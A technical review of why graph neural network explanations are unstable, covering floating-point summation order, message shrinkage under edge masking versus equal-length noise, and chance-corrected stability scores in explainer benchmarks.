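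On a graphics processor (GPU), many threads add messages to the same node's total at the same time. They typically use atomic additions, which ensure that no message is lost but do not fix the order in which messages are added. Debian's *scatter.py*, the source file of a library for such sums, contains a warning that the results vary for this reason. Gradients have the same problem because the forward pass copies each node's representation to its outgoing edges, and the backward pass adds up the gradients from those copies in no fixed order.

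A fixed summation order makes the result repeatable, but the result can still depend on how the nodes are numbered. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) points out that if a program adds messages in the order it stores the nodes, two copies of the same graph with different numbering can give different outputs. The paper's formal model avoids this by always adding numbers in increasing order. For $10^8$, 1 and $-10^8$, this always gives 0, although the correct sum is 1.

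### Measurements on GNNs

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured the effect of summation order on a two-layer GraphSAGE network, a GNN that adds or averages neighbours' features. They trained 1,000 models on the citation network Cora for ten epochs, with one summing operation as the only source of variation. No two models ended with the same weights, although all reached a similar loss.

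| Training | Inference | Mean relative difference in outputs | Share of output values that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Fixed order | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed order | Varying order | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | 12% |
| Varying order | Fixed order | $4.3\times10^{-6}$ | 16% |
| Varying order | Varying order | $5.1\times10^{-6}$ | 21% |

The second row is the relevant one for explaining an already trained model. The rows where the order varies during training compare different models.

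Such small differences mostly don't change predictions. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 forward passes through ten-layer GraphSAGE models and counted an input as misclassified if any pass got it wrong. The models classified an average of 405 out of 500 inputs correctly, whether the order of addition was fixed or varied. The most harmful order they found in a search lowered the average to 402. The effect was larger for inputs that an attack had already moved towards the decision boundary, and in one such case the worst order reduced the average from 316 to 298.

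Neither study measured attribution scores, and there seem to be no published direct measurements of how summation order alone affects them. As a rough estimate, if edge scores vary by about as much as the outputs in the second row, two scores near 0.6 could swap places only when they are within about 0.000003 of each other. Summation order would then be a minor cause of instability, except among edges whose scores are tied or very nearly tied.

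Gradients may vary more than outputs do, because a rounding error can push a unit's input across the ReLU corner, where the gradient jumps. Measuring outputs can't rule out such jumps. Such jumps are probably rare, because if the inputs to ReLU units are spread evenly over a range of about 1, only about two in a million lie within $10^{-6}$ of the corner.

Lower precision makes the errors much larger. *Design-CP* (2026) describes a protein-design model that averages atom features in no fixed order, much as a GNN averages messages. In bfloat16, the averages differed by about 0.06 between GPUs, and later layers increased the differences to about 0.5. Differences of that size could change the ranking of edges even when their scores are clearly different.

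### Checks for each fault

Tests that vary only the arithmetic can isolate rounding error, unlike tests that alter the graph. When Agarwal and colleagues rewire edges, the model's computation may change, and the right explanation may change with it. If the graph, weights and random draws are fixed and only the arithmetic varies, the exact gradients stay the same. Any difference between two sets of gradient scores must then come from rounding, though a ReLU corner may have magnified it.

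| Suspected fault | Check | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability rounds to 1 | Differentiate the logit instead | Tied zeros turn into a ranking |
| Mask value rounds to 1 | Rank edges by $M$ or $q$, before the sigmoid | Tied edges separate |
| Logarithm of zero | Search the loss and gradients for "not a number", then compute the loss from logits or add a guard | The invalid values disappear |
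| Normalised noise | Compare the largest raw score with the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit scores | The two are of similar size |
| Order of addition | Shuffle the edge list, then switch on deterministic operations | Scores change with the shuffle but not between fixed-order runs |

The 64-bit run should start from the same 32-bit weights, converted rather than retrained. A learned mask also needs the same starting values, generated once and converted, because the same seed may produce different draws in another precision. Rounding errors should shrink by a factor of several hundred million. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic helps diagnose saturation but only partly fixes it, since the probability for a logit of 40 still rounds to 1.

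Shuffling the edges is a stricter test than rerunning the same code. In a simple linear classifier, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that deliberate reordering produced a range of errors about three times as wide as 1,000 ordinary runs did. Other programs on the same GPU can also change the summation order, so reruns on an otherwise idle machine may vary less than they would in practice.

Deterministic operations fix the summation order in both the forward and backward passes. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* switches the common summing operations, including the backward pass of the copying step, to versions that always give the same result. It raises an error for operations that have no such version. The deterministic versions are slower. In the 2024 study, they increased inference time from 2.2 to 3.9 milliseconds and training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

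PyTorch's guarantee applies only when the software and hardware stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of GPU may divide the same matrix multiplication differently, and that their circuits round intermediate results differently. An explanation that is identical on every run on one machine can therefore change on another.

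## Controlled experiments on message size under masking

A mask can distort a prediction even in exact arithmetic, because it weakens an edge's information relative to the other edges and also shrinks the signal that reaches the next layer. Either effect could cause a change in the prediction.

Message size alone can change a prediction, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a three-layer GNN sums messages and uses ReLU, without biases or self-connections. Masking every edge by 0.5 preserves the edges' relative strengths but halves the signal at each layer, so a logit of 4 falls to 0.5 and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.982 to 0.622. GNNExplainer's masks start near 0.5, so its first steps run the model with messages scaled down by roughly this much.

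In *NICE*, Luo and colleagues call this shrinkage "scale drift". In their main experiments, they fix the explanation in advance and vary only how they apply it to the model, so edge selection can't explain differences in the results.

### How much a mask shrinks the messages

Let $\eta_e$ be edge $e$'s share of a layer's message scale (the mean squared length of its messages), and $\rho_e$ the edge's mask value. Masking multiplies the squared length of a message by $\rho_e^2$, so

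$$\frac{\mathcal S_{\text{mask}}^{(l)}}{\mathcal S^{(l)}} = \sum_e \rho_e^2\,\eta_e^{(l)} = 1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e^{(l)}.$$

Theorem 1 of the paper gives this as an upper bound, but the proof establishes equality. If every edge has a mask value of 0.5, the message scale falls to a quarter of its original value. If only one edge has that mask value and it carries 20% of the scale, the message scale falls to $1 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.85$ of its original value.

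Corollary 2 extends the result to several layers. If an edge with mask value $\rho_e$ carries at least a share $\underline\eta$ of the scale in each of $L$ layers, the product of the layer ratios is at most $[1-(1-\rho_e^2)\underline\eta]^L$. For the edge that carries 20%, the bound over three layers is $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$.

The proof in the appendix holds the representations that enter each layer fixed, so each ratio compares a layer's messages with and without that layer's own mask and leaves out the effect of earlier masks on the layer's input. The ratios therefore don't imply that the messages in the third layer have at most 61% of their original scale. For example, if the edge leads into a node that sends no messages, masking it affects no other message, and the scale in the third layer is 85% of the original.

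Because its inputs are fixed, the theorem holds for any biases and activation functions. These do matter for what actually happens in deeper layers. Suppose a node receives a single message of 1, processes it and sends on the result, and both layers use a mask value of 0.5. The product of the two layer ratios is always $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$, but the true ratio for the second layer varies:

| What the node does with its input | Second message, original | Second message, masked | Ratio of message scale |
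|---|---|---|---|
| Passes it on unchanged | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adds a bias of 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Subtracts 0.5, then applies ReLU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescales it to length 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Masking can make later messages longer. If two neighbours send 1 and −0.9, their sum is 0.1. A mask of 0.5 on the second edge raises the sum to 0.55, and if the node sends this along an unmasked edge, the next message has about 30 times its original squared length. So the claim that drift grows at least linearly with depth holds for the summed logarithms in the corollary, but not for masked networks in general.

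The measurements are better evidence about real networks. Luo and colleagues kept the ground-truth edges, masked the rest, and recorded the message scale in every layer. They tested GINs, which sum messages, and graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which weight each message according to the degrees of the two nodes. In both, masking made the messages smaller in the first layer, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers.

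### Noise in place of silence

The alternative that Luo and colleagues propose replaces a message with noise of the same length. For a message $m$, they draw a vector $\epsilon$ that has the length of $m$ but a random direction, and mix the two:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The squared length of the mixture is

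$$\lVert\tilde m\rVert^2 = \rho\lVert m\rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2 + 2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\;m\cdot\epsilon.$$

The first two terms add up to $\lVert m\rVert^2$. The last term averages to zero because $\epsilon$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The squared length therefore equals $\lVert m\rVert^2$ on average, but with 32 numbers per message (the width of the hidden layers in these experiments) and $\rho = 0.25$, a typical draw is about 15% off.

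Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, had already explained image classifiers by mixing features with noise of the same mean and variance. They used weights of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and noted that the mixture doesn't generally keep the feature's original variance. For example, the variance is halved when the noise is independent and $\lambda$ is fixed at one half. The square roots in the newer formula avoid this loss.

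Noise doesn't guarantee a good explanation, however. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted Schulz and colleagues' method to GNNs and ran it on the black and blue edges task, only 55.3% of the edges it selected were correct, and it found 51.5% of the correct edges. Integrated gradients scored 88.3% and 93.5%. The adapted method differs from *NICE* in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence about the newer one. (How accurately NICE itself finds known explanations is a separate question from what noise does to the model.)

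### The comparison with the edges held fixed

Luo and colleagues used trained GINs and selected test molecules that were in the positive class, were correctly classified and had a known explanation. They kept the messages on the ground-truth edges and either set all other messages to zero or replaced them with noise. For each explanation, they repeated this with 20 random sets of edges of the same size. They averaged each noise result over 50 draws.

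They measured two distances. One is the change in the graph's final representation $h$, relative to its original length:

$$D_{\text{repr}} = \frac{\lVert\tilde h - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

(A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The other is the drop in the log-probability of the original class, with any increase counted as zero:

$$D_{\text{pred}} = \max\big(0,\; \ln p - \ln\tilde p\big)$$

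In the table, each cell gives the average for masking first and for noise second.

| Dataset | Representation, ground truth kept | Representation, random edges kept | Prediction, ground truth kept | Prediction, random edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.31 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.44 |
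| Benzene | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.19 |

The first two tasks come from a chemistry benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025). In Rings-Count, the model predicts whether a molecule has more than four rings, and in Rings-Max, it predicts whether a molecule has a ring of more than six atoms. On Rings-Count, masking reduces the probability of the original class to about 57% of its value ($e^{-0.57}$), while noise leaves it at about 98%. Both leave the same edges intact, so the difference must come from how they perturb the other messages.

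The paper's main text reports that noise reduces the representation distance by 70.9% and the prediction degradation by 78.8%, but these figures average only the two ring tasks with ground-truth edges kept. On the other four datasets, reported in an appendix, noise still keeps the representation closer to the original in seven of eight comparisons and ties in the other. However, it degrades the prediction more in six of the eight, including all four with random edges.

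Part of this disadvantage may come from how degradation is measured. Noise that raises the log-probability by 0.1 in half the draws and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half has no average effect, but its measured degradation is 0.05 because increases count as zero. This could matter for a small difference, such as 0.16 against 0.17, but it probably doesn't explain 0.29 against 0.44.

Masking can also damage the prediction even when the representation distance is small. On Benzene, it moves the representation by only 3% but roughly halves the probability of the original class. On Alkane-Carbonyl, it moves the representation by 92% but damages the prediction less. Noise improves representation distance more consistently than it improves predictions, but representation distance matters less for an explainer because the explainer learns from predictions.

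Noise nearly eliminates the damage on Rings-Count but makes almost no difference on Benzene, even though masking appears to remove more message scale on Benzene. Ground-truth edges make up on average 61% of the edges on Rings-Count and 46% on Rings-Max, but only 1% to 13% on the other four datasets. (These averages cover all the graphs in the paper's main evaluation, so they may differ for the selected molecules.) If messages are of similar length, masking removes about 39% of the first layer's message scale on Rings-Count and 87% on Benzene. If shrinkage were the main cause of the damage, noise should help most where masking removes the most scale, so these results suggest that it is not. A simpler explanation is that noise in a minority of a model's messages harms it less than noise in nearly all of them.

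Luo and colleagues also plot the model's confidence on four datasets. In these plots, noise mostly preserves high confidence, while masking produces a cluster of predictions near zero on Benzene and Rings-Count. The Benzene cluster is hard to reconcile with the average drop in log-probability. A fall from near-certainty to below 5% is a drop of about 3, but the drops under masking on Benzene have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so no more than about 1% of the graphs can have dropped that far. The plots add little support, although they may include other graphs.

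To be useful to an explainer, a perturbation should also preserve the prediction better when the ground-truth edges are kept than when random edges are kept. Masking and noise each do this on three of the six datasets. On Rings-Max, noise gives 0.14 for the ground truth and 0.13 for random edges. Some of these differences are small compared with the spread between graphs, and a trained GNN may not rely on the annotated edges at all. Still, the comparison offers no evidence that noise distinguishes ground-truth edges from random ones better than masking does.

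### Equal messages, unequal sums

Noise preserves the expected squared length of each message, but a node in a GIN processes the sum of its messages. If nine messages of length 1 point the same way, their sum has length 9. Nine random vectors of length 1 mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 3.

In general, with independent noise on each edge, the expected squared length of the sum is

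$$\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert\sum_i \tilde m_i\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i\lVert m_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{\rho_i\rho_j}\;m_i\cdot m_j.$$

The first term is what the method preserves. The second measures how far the messages point in the same direction, and it shrinks as the messages become noisier. For the nine aligned messages, with the same $\rho$ on every edge:

| $\rho$ | Length of the sum with masking | Typical length of the sum with noise |
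|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

So noise shrinks the signal, but less than masking does. If the original messages cancel, noise enlarges the signal instead. For example, messages of 1 and −1 along the same direction sum to zero, while two random vectors of length 1 typically sum to a vector of length about 1.4.

How much this matters depends on how well aligned real messages are. Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues (2024), in *GNN-VPA*, assume independent messages to show that the variance of a sum grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, but acknowledge that the assumption is too strong. *GemNet* (2021), a paper on a GNN for molecules, notes that messages are correlated because they all pass through the same weight matrices. If each layer ends in a ReLU, messages from the second layer on also have no negative entries, unless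 a further step changes the signs. Two such messages can't point in opposite directions, so within a layer noise can only reduce the expected squared length of their sum.

In molecules the loss is limited because atoms have few neighbours. Three identical messages of length 1 sum to a vector of length 3, and replacing them with noise reduces this to about 1.7. A GIN also adds the node's own representation, which the noise doesn't replace. Messages in later layers depend on the sums in earlier ones, so the layer-by-layer measurements partly capture the loss. Luo and colleagues found that message scale in those later layers stayed much closer to the original with noise than with masking. Their claim of stable scale is therefore reasonable as an observation about the networks they tested, but their proof covers only individual messages and takes the input to their layer as given.

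### When size is part of the information

In a GNN that sums messages, the size of a signal can itself be information, but the argument for noise assumes that size is a nuisance that should stay constant while the information changes. Schneckenreiter and colleagues trained GINs on social networks in which every node had the same features. GINs that averaged messages scored 50.0% on two binary classification tasks, no better than guessing, while GINs that summed them scored 71.8% and 85.5%. The average of identical messages is the same for two neighbours as for twenty, but their sum grows with the number of neighbours.

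A model that counts rings could well use the size of its signal in a similar way. If so, noise of equal length would leave some of the evidence in place, and the small degradation on Rings-Count would partly reflect incomplete removal. This is harder to rule out because all the test graphs belong to the positive class, so a perturbation that pushed every molecule towards "more than four rings" would also show almost no degradation. Running the same comparison on negative molecules would reveal such a bias.

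In research on language models, Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) distinguish deleting a component's information from "spoofing", or inserting misleading information. They call an ablation total only if the replacement value doesn't depend on the input. By this definition, equal-length noise is a partial ablation, because it keeps the original message's length, which depends on the input.

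Li and Janson also show that a realistically sized replacement can mislead a model. They replaced components of the language model GPT-2 with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the resulting loss was 11.1% of the loss from replacing the component with zero, and 17.7% of the loss from replacing it with its value on another input. Values from other inputs have a normal size, so most of the damage they did came from their misleading content. Random directions in a GNN could have a similar effect, which would fit the larger prediction damage on four of the datasets.

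*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component of a language model, since nothing makes it a neutral state. In a GIN, however, a zero message has the same effect as a missing edge. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two are equivalent if a GNN adds its messages with weights that don't depend on which other edges are present. In nine sets of trained GINs, the logits with a zero message and with a missing edge differed by less than 0.00001.

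The masks in the comparison are all 0 or 1 and the models are GINs, so the masked output is the model's output for a graph that contains only the selected edges. If the question is what the model would predict without the other edges, the smaller signal is part of the correct answer. The reduced graph may be unlike anything in the training data, but the same is true of a molecule with random messages. Luo and colleagues accept that deleting edges naturally makes messages smaller, and they don't present noise as an approximation to deletion. Their objection applies more strongly to fractional masks, because no real graph contains half an edge, but the comparison doesn't include any.

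Two further controls would help separate the effect of message size from that of lost information. One is to delete the same edges and enlarge the remaining messages to compensate. *RADE* (2026) uses such a correction when it randomly drops edges in training. If each edge is dropped with probability $p$, multiplying the remaining messages by $1/(1-p)$ keeps their expected sum unchanged. On Rings-Count, where about 61% of edges are in the explanation, the factor would be about 1.6. If this restored the prediction, message size would be the likely cause of the damage. The other control is to multiply all messages by the same factor, as in the three-layer example, and measure how much the prediction changes when the edges' relative weights stay the same.

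### Averaging networks and repeated runs

In GNNs that average messages, masking edges shrinks the result in a way that deleting them does not. If a node has three neighbours, each sending 3, deleting two of the edges leaves the average at 3, but masking them to zero lowers it to 1 because the program still divides by three. GCNs and attention networks have a related problem, since deleting an edge changes the weights of the remaining messages and masking it usually doesn't.

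Di Mauro and colleagues compared the logits after deleting edges with the logits after masking them, using untrained networks on a small graph and trying every possible set of removed edges. The largest gap was 0.605 for a GCN, 0.715 for an attention network called GATv2, 0.410 for a network that averages messages and zero for a GIN. The GIN comparison in *NICE* therefore can't show how much noise would help in the other three architectures. The case for replacing masks may well be stronger there, because part of the shrinkage is an artefact of masking. Luo and colleagues found shrinking messages in GCNs but reported the effects on representations and predictions only for GINs.

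The comparison also does not show whether noise would make explanations more stable, because it fixes the edges in advance and no explainer has to choose any. Shrinkage could contribute to unstable masks, since the logits' scale strongly affects the values that GNNExplainer learns, but interchangeable edges would remain interchangeable under noise. Noise also adds randomness, though NICE averages 16 draws at each training step, which reduces the random error to a quarter of a single draw's. A direct test would run the same explainer several times with masking and several times with noise, from matching starting values, and compare how much the top-$k$ lists overlap in each case.

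## Benchmarks that rerun explainers or disturb the graph

Benchmarks measure instability across many trained networks. They run an explainer several times, or change the graph slightly and explain it again, and compare the results. Interpreting the scores requires knowing how similar two random explanations would be and how much the explainer's output varies when nothing has changed. Most published benchmarks leave out at least one of these baselines.

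### Noise in the features and edges

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal et al.) compares nine methods on nine datasets. Two are baselines that pick features or edges at random. The other seven are plain gradients, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMASK, GraphLIME and PGMExplainer. GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the predictions around a node, and PGMExplainer fits a Bayesian network.

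To disturb a node, they pick each of its features with probability 0.1, add standard normal noise to the picked features, and rewire the node's edges with a small probability. They explain the node before and after these changes, each time producing a binary mask that marks the top 25% of features or edges. They then compare the two masks by normalised L1 distance, which is the share of entries that differ.

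The table gives the average distance for two of the datasets. Credit defaulter links 30,000 people with similar payment behaviour and demographics, and ogbn-arxiv links 169,343 computer science papers by citation. The middle column comes from a separate fairness test, which flips only the age feature.

| Method | Credit defaulter, noise | Credit defaulter, one feature flipped | ogbn-arxiv, noise |
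|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.426 | 0.424 | 0.375 |
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| Plain gradients | 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.359 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.225 | 0.063 | 0.374 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.270 |
| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.366 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.348 | 0.381 |

Two random masks of this size have an expected distance of 0.375. GNNExplainer scores 0.375 and 0.376, so its selections before and after the disturbance overlap no more than two random ones would. PGExplainer is barely better on Credit defaulter and no better on ogbn-arxiv.

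The chance level differs from 0.375 on some datasets. Credit defaulter has only 13 features, and a quarter of 13 is 3.25. If the program rounds this up to 4, two random masks should disagree on $2 \times \frac{4}{13} \times \frac{9}{13} = 0.426$ of the features, which is exactly the random baseline's score. The same calculation matches the random-feature scores on the paper's two other small datasets with personal data, which have 18 and 27 features. This is good evidence that the metric compares binary masks of about the stated size.

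Dividing each score by its chance level makes the methods easier to compare. On Credit defaulter, the distance is 78% of chance for plain gradients, 33% for integrated gradients and 10% for GraphMASK. On ogbn-arxiv, it is 96% for plain gradients, 99% for integrated gradients and 33% for GraphMASK. Integrated gradients look fairly stable on Credit defaulter but random on ogbn-arxiv. The correction assumes that every mask marks the full quarter. A method that marks fewer entries automatically gets a smaller distance, which may make GraphLIME and PGMExplainer look more stable than they are, since they tend to produce sparse explanations.

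### Whether random starting values are enough

GNNExplainer starts each explanation from random mask values, so two explanations can differ because the graph was disturbed, because the starting values changed, or both. Agarwal and colleagues did not rerun the explainer on an unchanged node, which would have separated the two effects. New starting values alone could produce a score of 0.375, and two observations suggest that they account for most of it.

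GNNExplainer's score barely depends on the kind of disturbance, which points to variation between runs. On Credit defaulter, the noise changes an average of 1.3 of the 13 features and may come with rewired edges, while the fairness test only flips age. The distance for plain gradients falls from 0.333 with the noise to 0.171 with the flip, but for GNNExplainer it falls only from 0.375 to 0.366. PGMExplainer's score hardly changes either, which suggests that it also varies between runs, though much less.

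The other is that the score rules out all but a very small stable core of edges. If GNNExplainer always found the same important 5% of edges and chose another 20% at random, the distance would be 0.316. With a fixed core of only 1%, it would be 0.364. An explainer whose random start decides the order of the edges would score 0.375 even on an undisturbed graph. This could easily happen when most edges have gradients near zero, because the penalties then move their mask values without changing their order.

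PGExplainer's near-chance scores are harder to explain this way. It needs no random start once its scoring network is trained, so its scores would vary between runs only if the program retrained the network or kept drawing random edge weights. Otherwise, the scores must be very sensitive to the noise.

That noise is also much larger than the infinitesimal changes in the paper's definition of stability, since a standard normal draw typically has a size of about 0.8. Each paper in the citation network Cora has 1,433 features, each of which is 1 if a particular word occurs in it and 0 if it doesn't. About 143 of these features receive noise nearly as large as the difference between those two values. The explanation arguably should change after that, even if the predicted class stays the same.

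Some scores for Cora, PubMed and Citeseer are also too high for masks that each mark 25% of the entries, since two such masks can disagree on at most half of them. Integrated gradients score 0.894, 0.855 and 0.896 on these datasets, and GraphMASK scores 0.600 on Cora and 0.742 on PubMed. Ties may be the cause. With a baseline of zero, every absent word has an integrated gradient of exactly 0, so if the program keeps all features at or above the threshold, it can select nearly every word before the noise is added and only a small share afterwards. The random-feature baseline scores 0.18 on these datasets, which corresponds to marking 10% of the features rather than 25%. Switching between all features and 10% of them would give a distance of 0.9.

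Agarwal and colleagues report that the methods based on a simpler stand-in model, GraphLIME and PGMExplainer, are on average 55.1% better on instability than the others. That average includes the three datasets with impossible values, so the individual results for the other datasets are more reliable.

### Rerunning explainers with different seeds

Kosan and colleagues provide the missing control in *GNNX-BENCH*. They ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same trained network and graphs, kept the ten highest-scoring edges, and calculated the Jaccard similarity for each pair of seeds. All the datasets contain molecules except Proteins, whose nodes are amino acids, and IMDB-B, whose nodes are actors who have appeared in films together.

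GNNExplainer and CF² fit a new mask to each graph, while PGExplainer, TAGExplainer and RCExplainer train a network on many graphs and then apply it to each one. The table shows the range over the three pairs of seeds.

| Dataset | Average edges per graph | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
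| Mutag | 20 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70–0.75 |

Only the seed changed between these runs, so none of the differences can come from the model. On IMDB-B, two GNNExplainer runs share about three of their ten edges. RCExplainer is the most stable method on five of the six datasets, and GNNExplainer is the least stable on most of them.

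Training on many graphs doesn't guarantee stability. Retraining PGExplainer changes about a third of the edges in its explanations on Mutag and up to 45% on Proteins. The three TAGExplainer runs on Mutag have pairwise similarities of 0.36, 0.43 and 0.72, so two of the runs agree fairly well and the third differs from both. A benchmark that used only the two similar runs would have made the method look much more stable.

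Kosan and colleagues note that GNNExplainer's explanations change between seeds while their quality stays about the same, and conclude that several equally good explanations exist. They measure quality by sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the model still predicts the same class from the selected edges alone. Their conclusion is plausible because interchangeable edges would produce this pattern, but a test that is easy to pass could also produce it. Ten edges are most of a 16-edge molecule, so many different selections of ten might preserve the prediction without any of them being a good explanation.

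### How much agreement comes from chance

GNNExplainer's similarity falls steadily as the graphs get larger, from 0.80 at 16 edges to 0.18 at 97. Part of this is arithmetic. Two random lists of $k$ edges from a graph with $n$ edges share $k^2/n$ edges on average, which gives a chance similarity of about

$$J_0 \approx \frac{k^2/n}{2k - k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}.$$

For ten edges and the average graph sizes, the similarity expected at random is 0.45 on AIDS, 0.34 on Mutag, 0.19 on Mutagenicity, 0.18 on NCI1, 0.07 on Proteins and 0.05 on IMDB-B. A similarity of 0.4 would therefore be slightly worse than random on AIDS and clearly better than random on IMDB-B.

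A common correction rescales the similarity so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}$$

Correcting for chance lowers GNNExplainer's result from 0.80 to 0.64 on AIDS and from 0.18 to 0.14 on IMDB-B. RCExplainer's average on IMDB-B falls only from 0.73 to 0.71.

These chance levels are rough, and they may be much too low. A graph with ten edges or fewer always gets a similarity of 1, because every edge makes the list. If half the graphs in a dataset had 8 edges and half had 24, the average would be 16, but the chance similarity would be 0.63 instead of 0.45. (An error in the other direction is possible too. If a program scores the two directions of each bond separately and keeps ten of those scores, chance on AIDS falls to about 0.18.)

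Another experiment in *GNNX-BENCH* offers a clue about the true level. Kosan and colleagues compared explanations of a GCN with explanations of three other architectures trained on the same data: a graph attention network, a graph isomorphism network and GraphSAGE. On AIDS, GNNExplainer's explanations of the GCN had a similarity of 0.80 with its explanations of each other network, the same as between two seeds on the GCN. On Proteins, the similarity was 0.28 both across architectures and between seeds. For CF², the similarity between explanations of the GCN and those of each other network was also 0.80 on AIDS and 0.28 on Proteins.

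Two explainers and four architectures would be unlikely to produce the same values if the values reflected what the models had learned. The values look more like the similarity between any two unrelated lists of edges on those graphs. If so, GNNExplainer's corrected stability on AIDS is 0 rather than 0.64, which would agree with its chance-level scores in the noise experiment. This isn't conclusive, because the four networks may instead rely on the same edges. Comparing random lists of ten edges from the same graphs would settle the question and take only a few seconds to compute.

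Chance agreement is an even bigger problem for counterfactual explainers, which look for a small change to the graph that alters the prediction. Kosan and colleagues compare the altered graphs, and RCExplainer's counterfactual version reaches similarities of 0.96 to 0.98 between seeds on Mutagenicity. But it typically removes one edge. If two runs each remove a different edge from a molecule with 31 edges, the remaining graphs share 29 of the 31 edges, a similarity of 0.94. Two runs that disagree completely about the explanation would therefore get an almost perfect score. Comparing the removed edges directly would avoid this.

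### Added edges and changed architectures

*GNNX-BENCH* also tests stability by adding edges between randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes and comparing each explainer's top edges before and after. Explainers trained on many graphs were consistently more stable than those that fit a new mask to each graph, and RCExplainer and PGExplainer did best. Similarity was lowest on IMDB-B. The paper attributes this to the larger number of possible explanations in dense graphs, but lower chance agreement would also reduce similarity.

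The comparison between the two groups isn't quite fair. A trained explainer scores the original and the disturbed graph with the same network, so the randomness of its training plays no part, while GNNExplainer has to fit a new mask to the disturbed graph. On IMDB-B, GNNExplainer's similarity is only 0.18 even without any disturbance, so we can learn almost nothing about its sensitivity to edges from a low score after adding them. PGExplainer's results under noise leave out the variation from retraining it.

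Two further tests changed node features and flipped edges. For Proteins, the feature noise was at most a tenth of each feature's standard deviation, much weaker than the noise in *Probing GNN Explainers*. For datasets with discrete features, a selected node received a different random feature, which in a molecule can mean a different kind of atom. GNNExplainer was again the least stable method. Flipping edges with a method from research on attacks against classifiers lowered similarity more than adding random edges did. But flips can also delete edges, and deleting an edge that was in the explanation automatically lowers similarity.

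Low similarity between explanations from different architectures is poor evidence against an explainer, because each architecture is a different model. Kosan and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a form of instability, and call it the hardest kind to avoid. RCExplainer's similarity falls from 0.85–0.91 across seeds to 0.37–0.42 across architectures on Proteins, and from 0.70–0.75 to 0.26–0.33 on IMDB-B. Since the method is nearly repeatable on one model, most of this drop must come from the change of model. GNNExplainer's results on AIDS and Proteins are more worrying, because its explanations vary as much within one model as between models.

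### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer measurements cover more methods and repeat the explanations more often. In *Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026, Nerini and colleagues ran eight explainers on ten node- and edge-level classification and regression tasks. For each task they explained 100 predictions of two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks, about two million explanations in total. To measure stability, they generated 30 to 100 pairs of explanations for the same prediction without changing the graph or the model.

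Their score compares the raw edge scores instead of a top-$k$ list. They scale each vector of scores to length 1 and calculate

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert\hat s_1 - \hat s_2\rVert}{2}.$$

All six methods that pass gradients or relevance backwards through the network score 1.00, as expected, because they involve no random draws. GNNExplainer scores between 0.96 and 0.99 for edges, depending on the task, and GraphMASK scores between 0.80 and 0.89.

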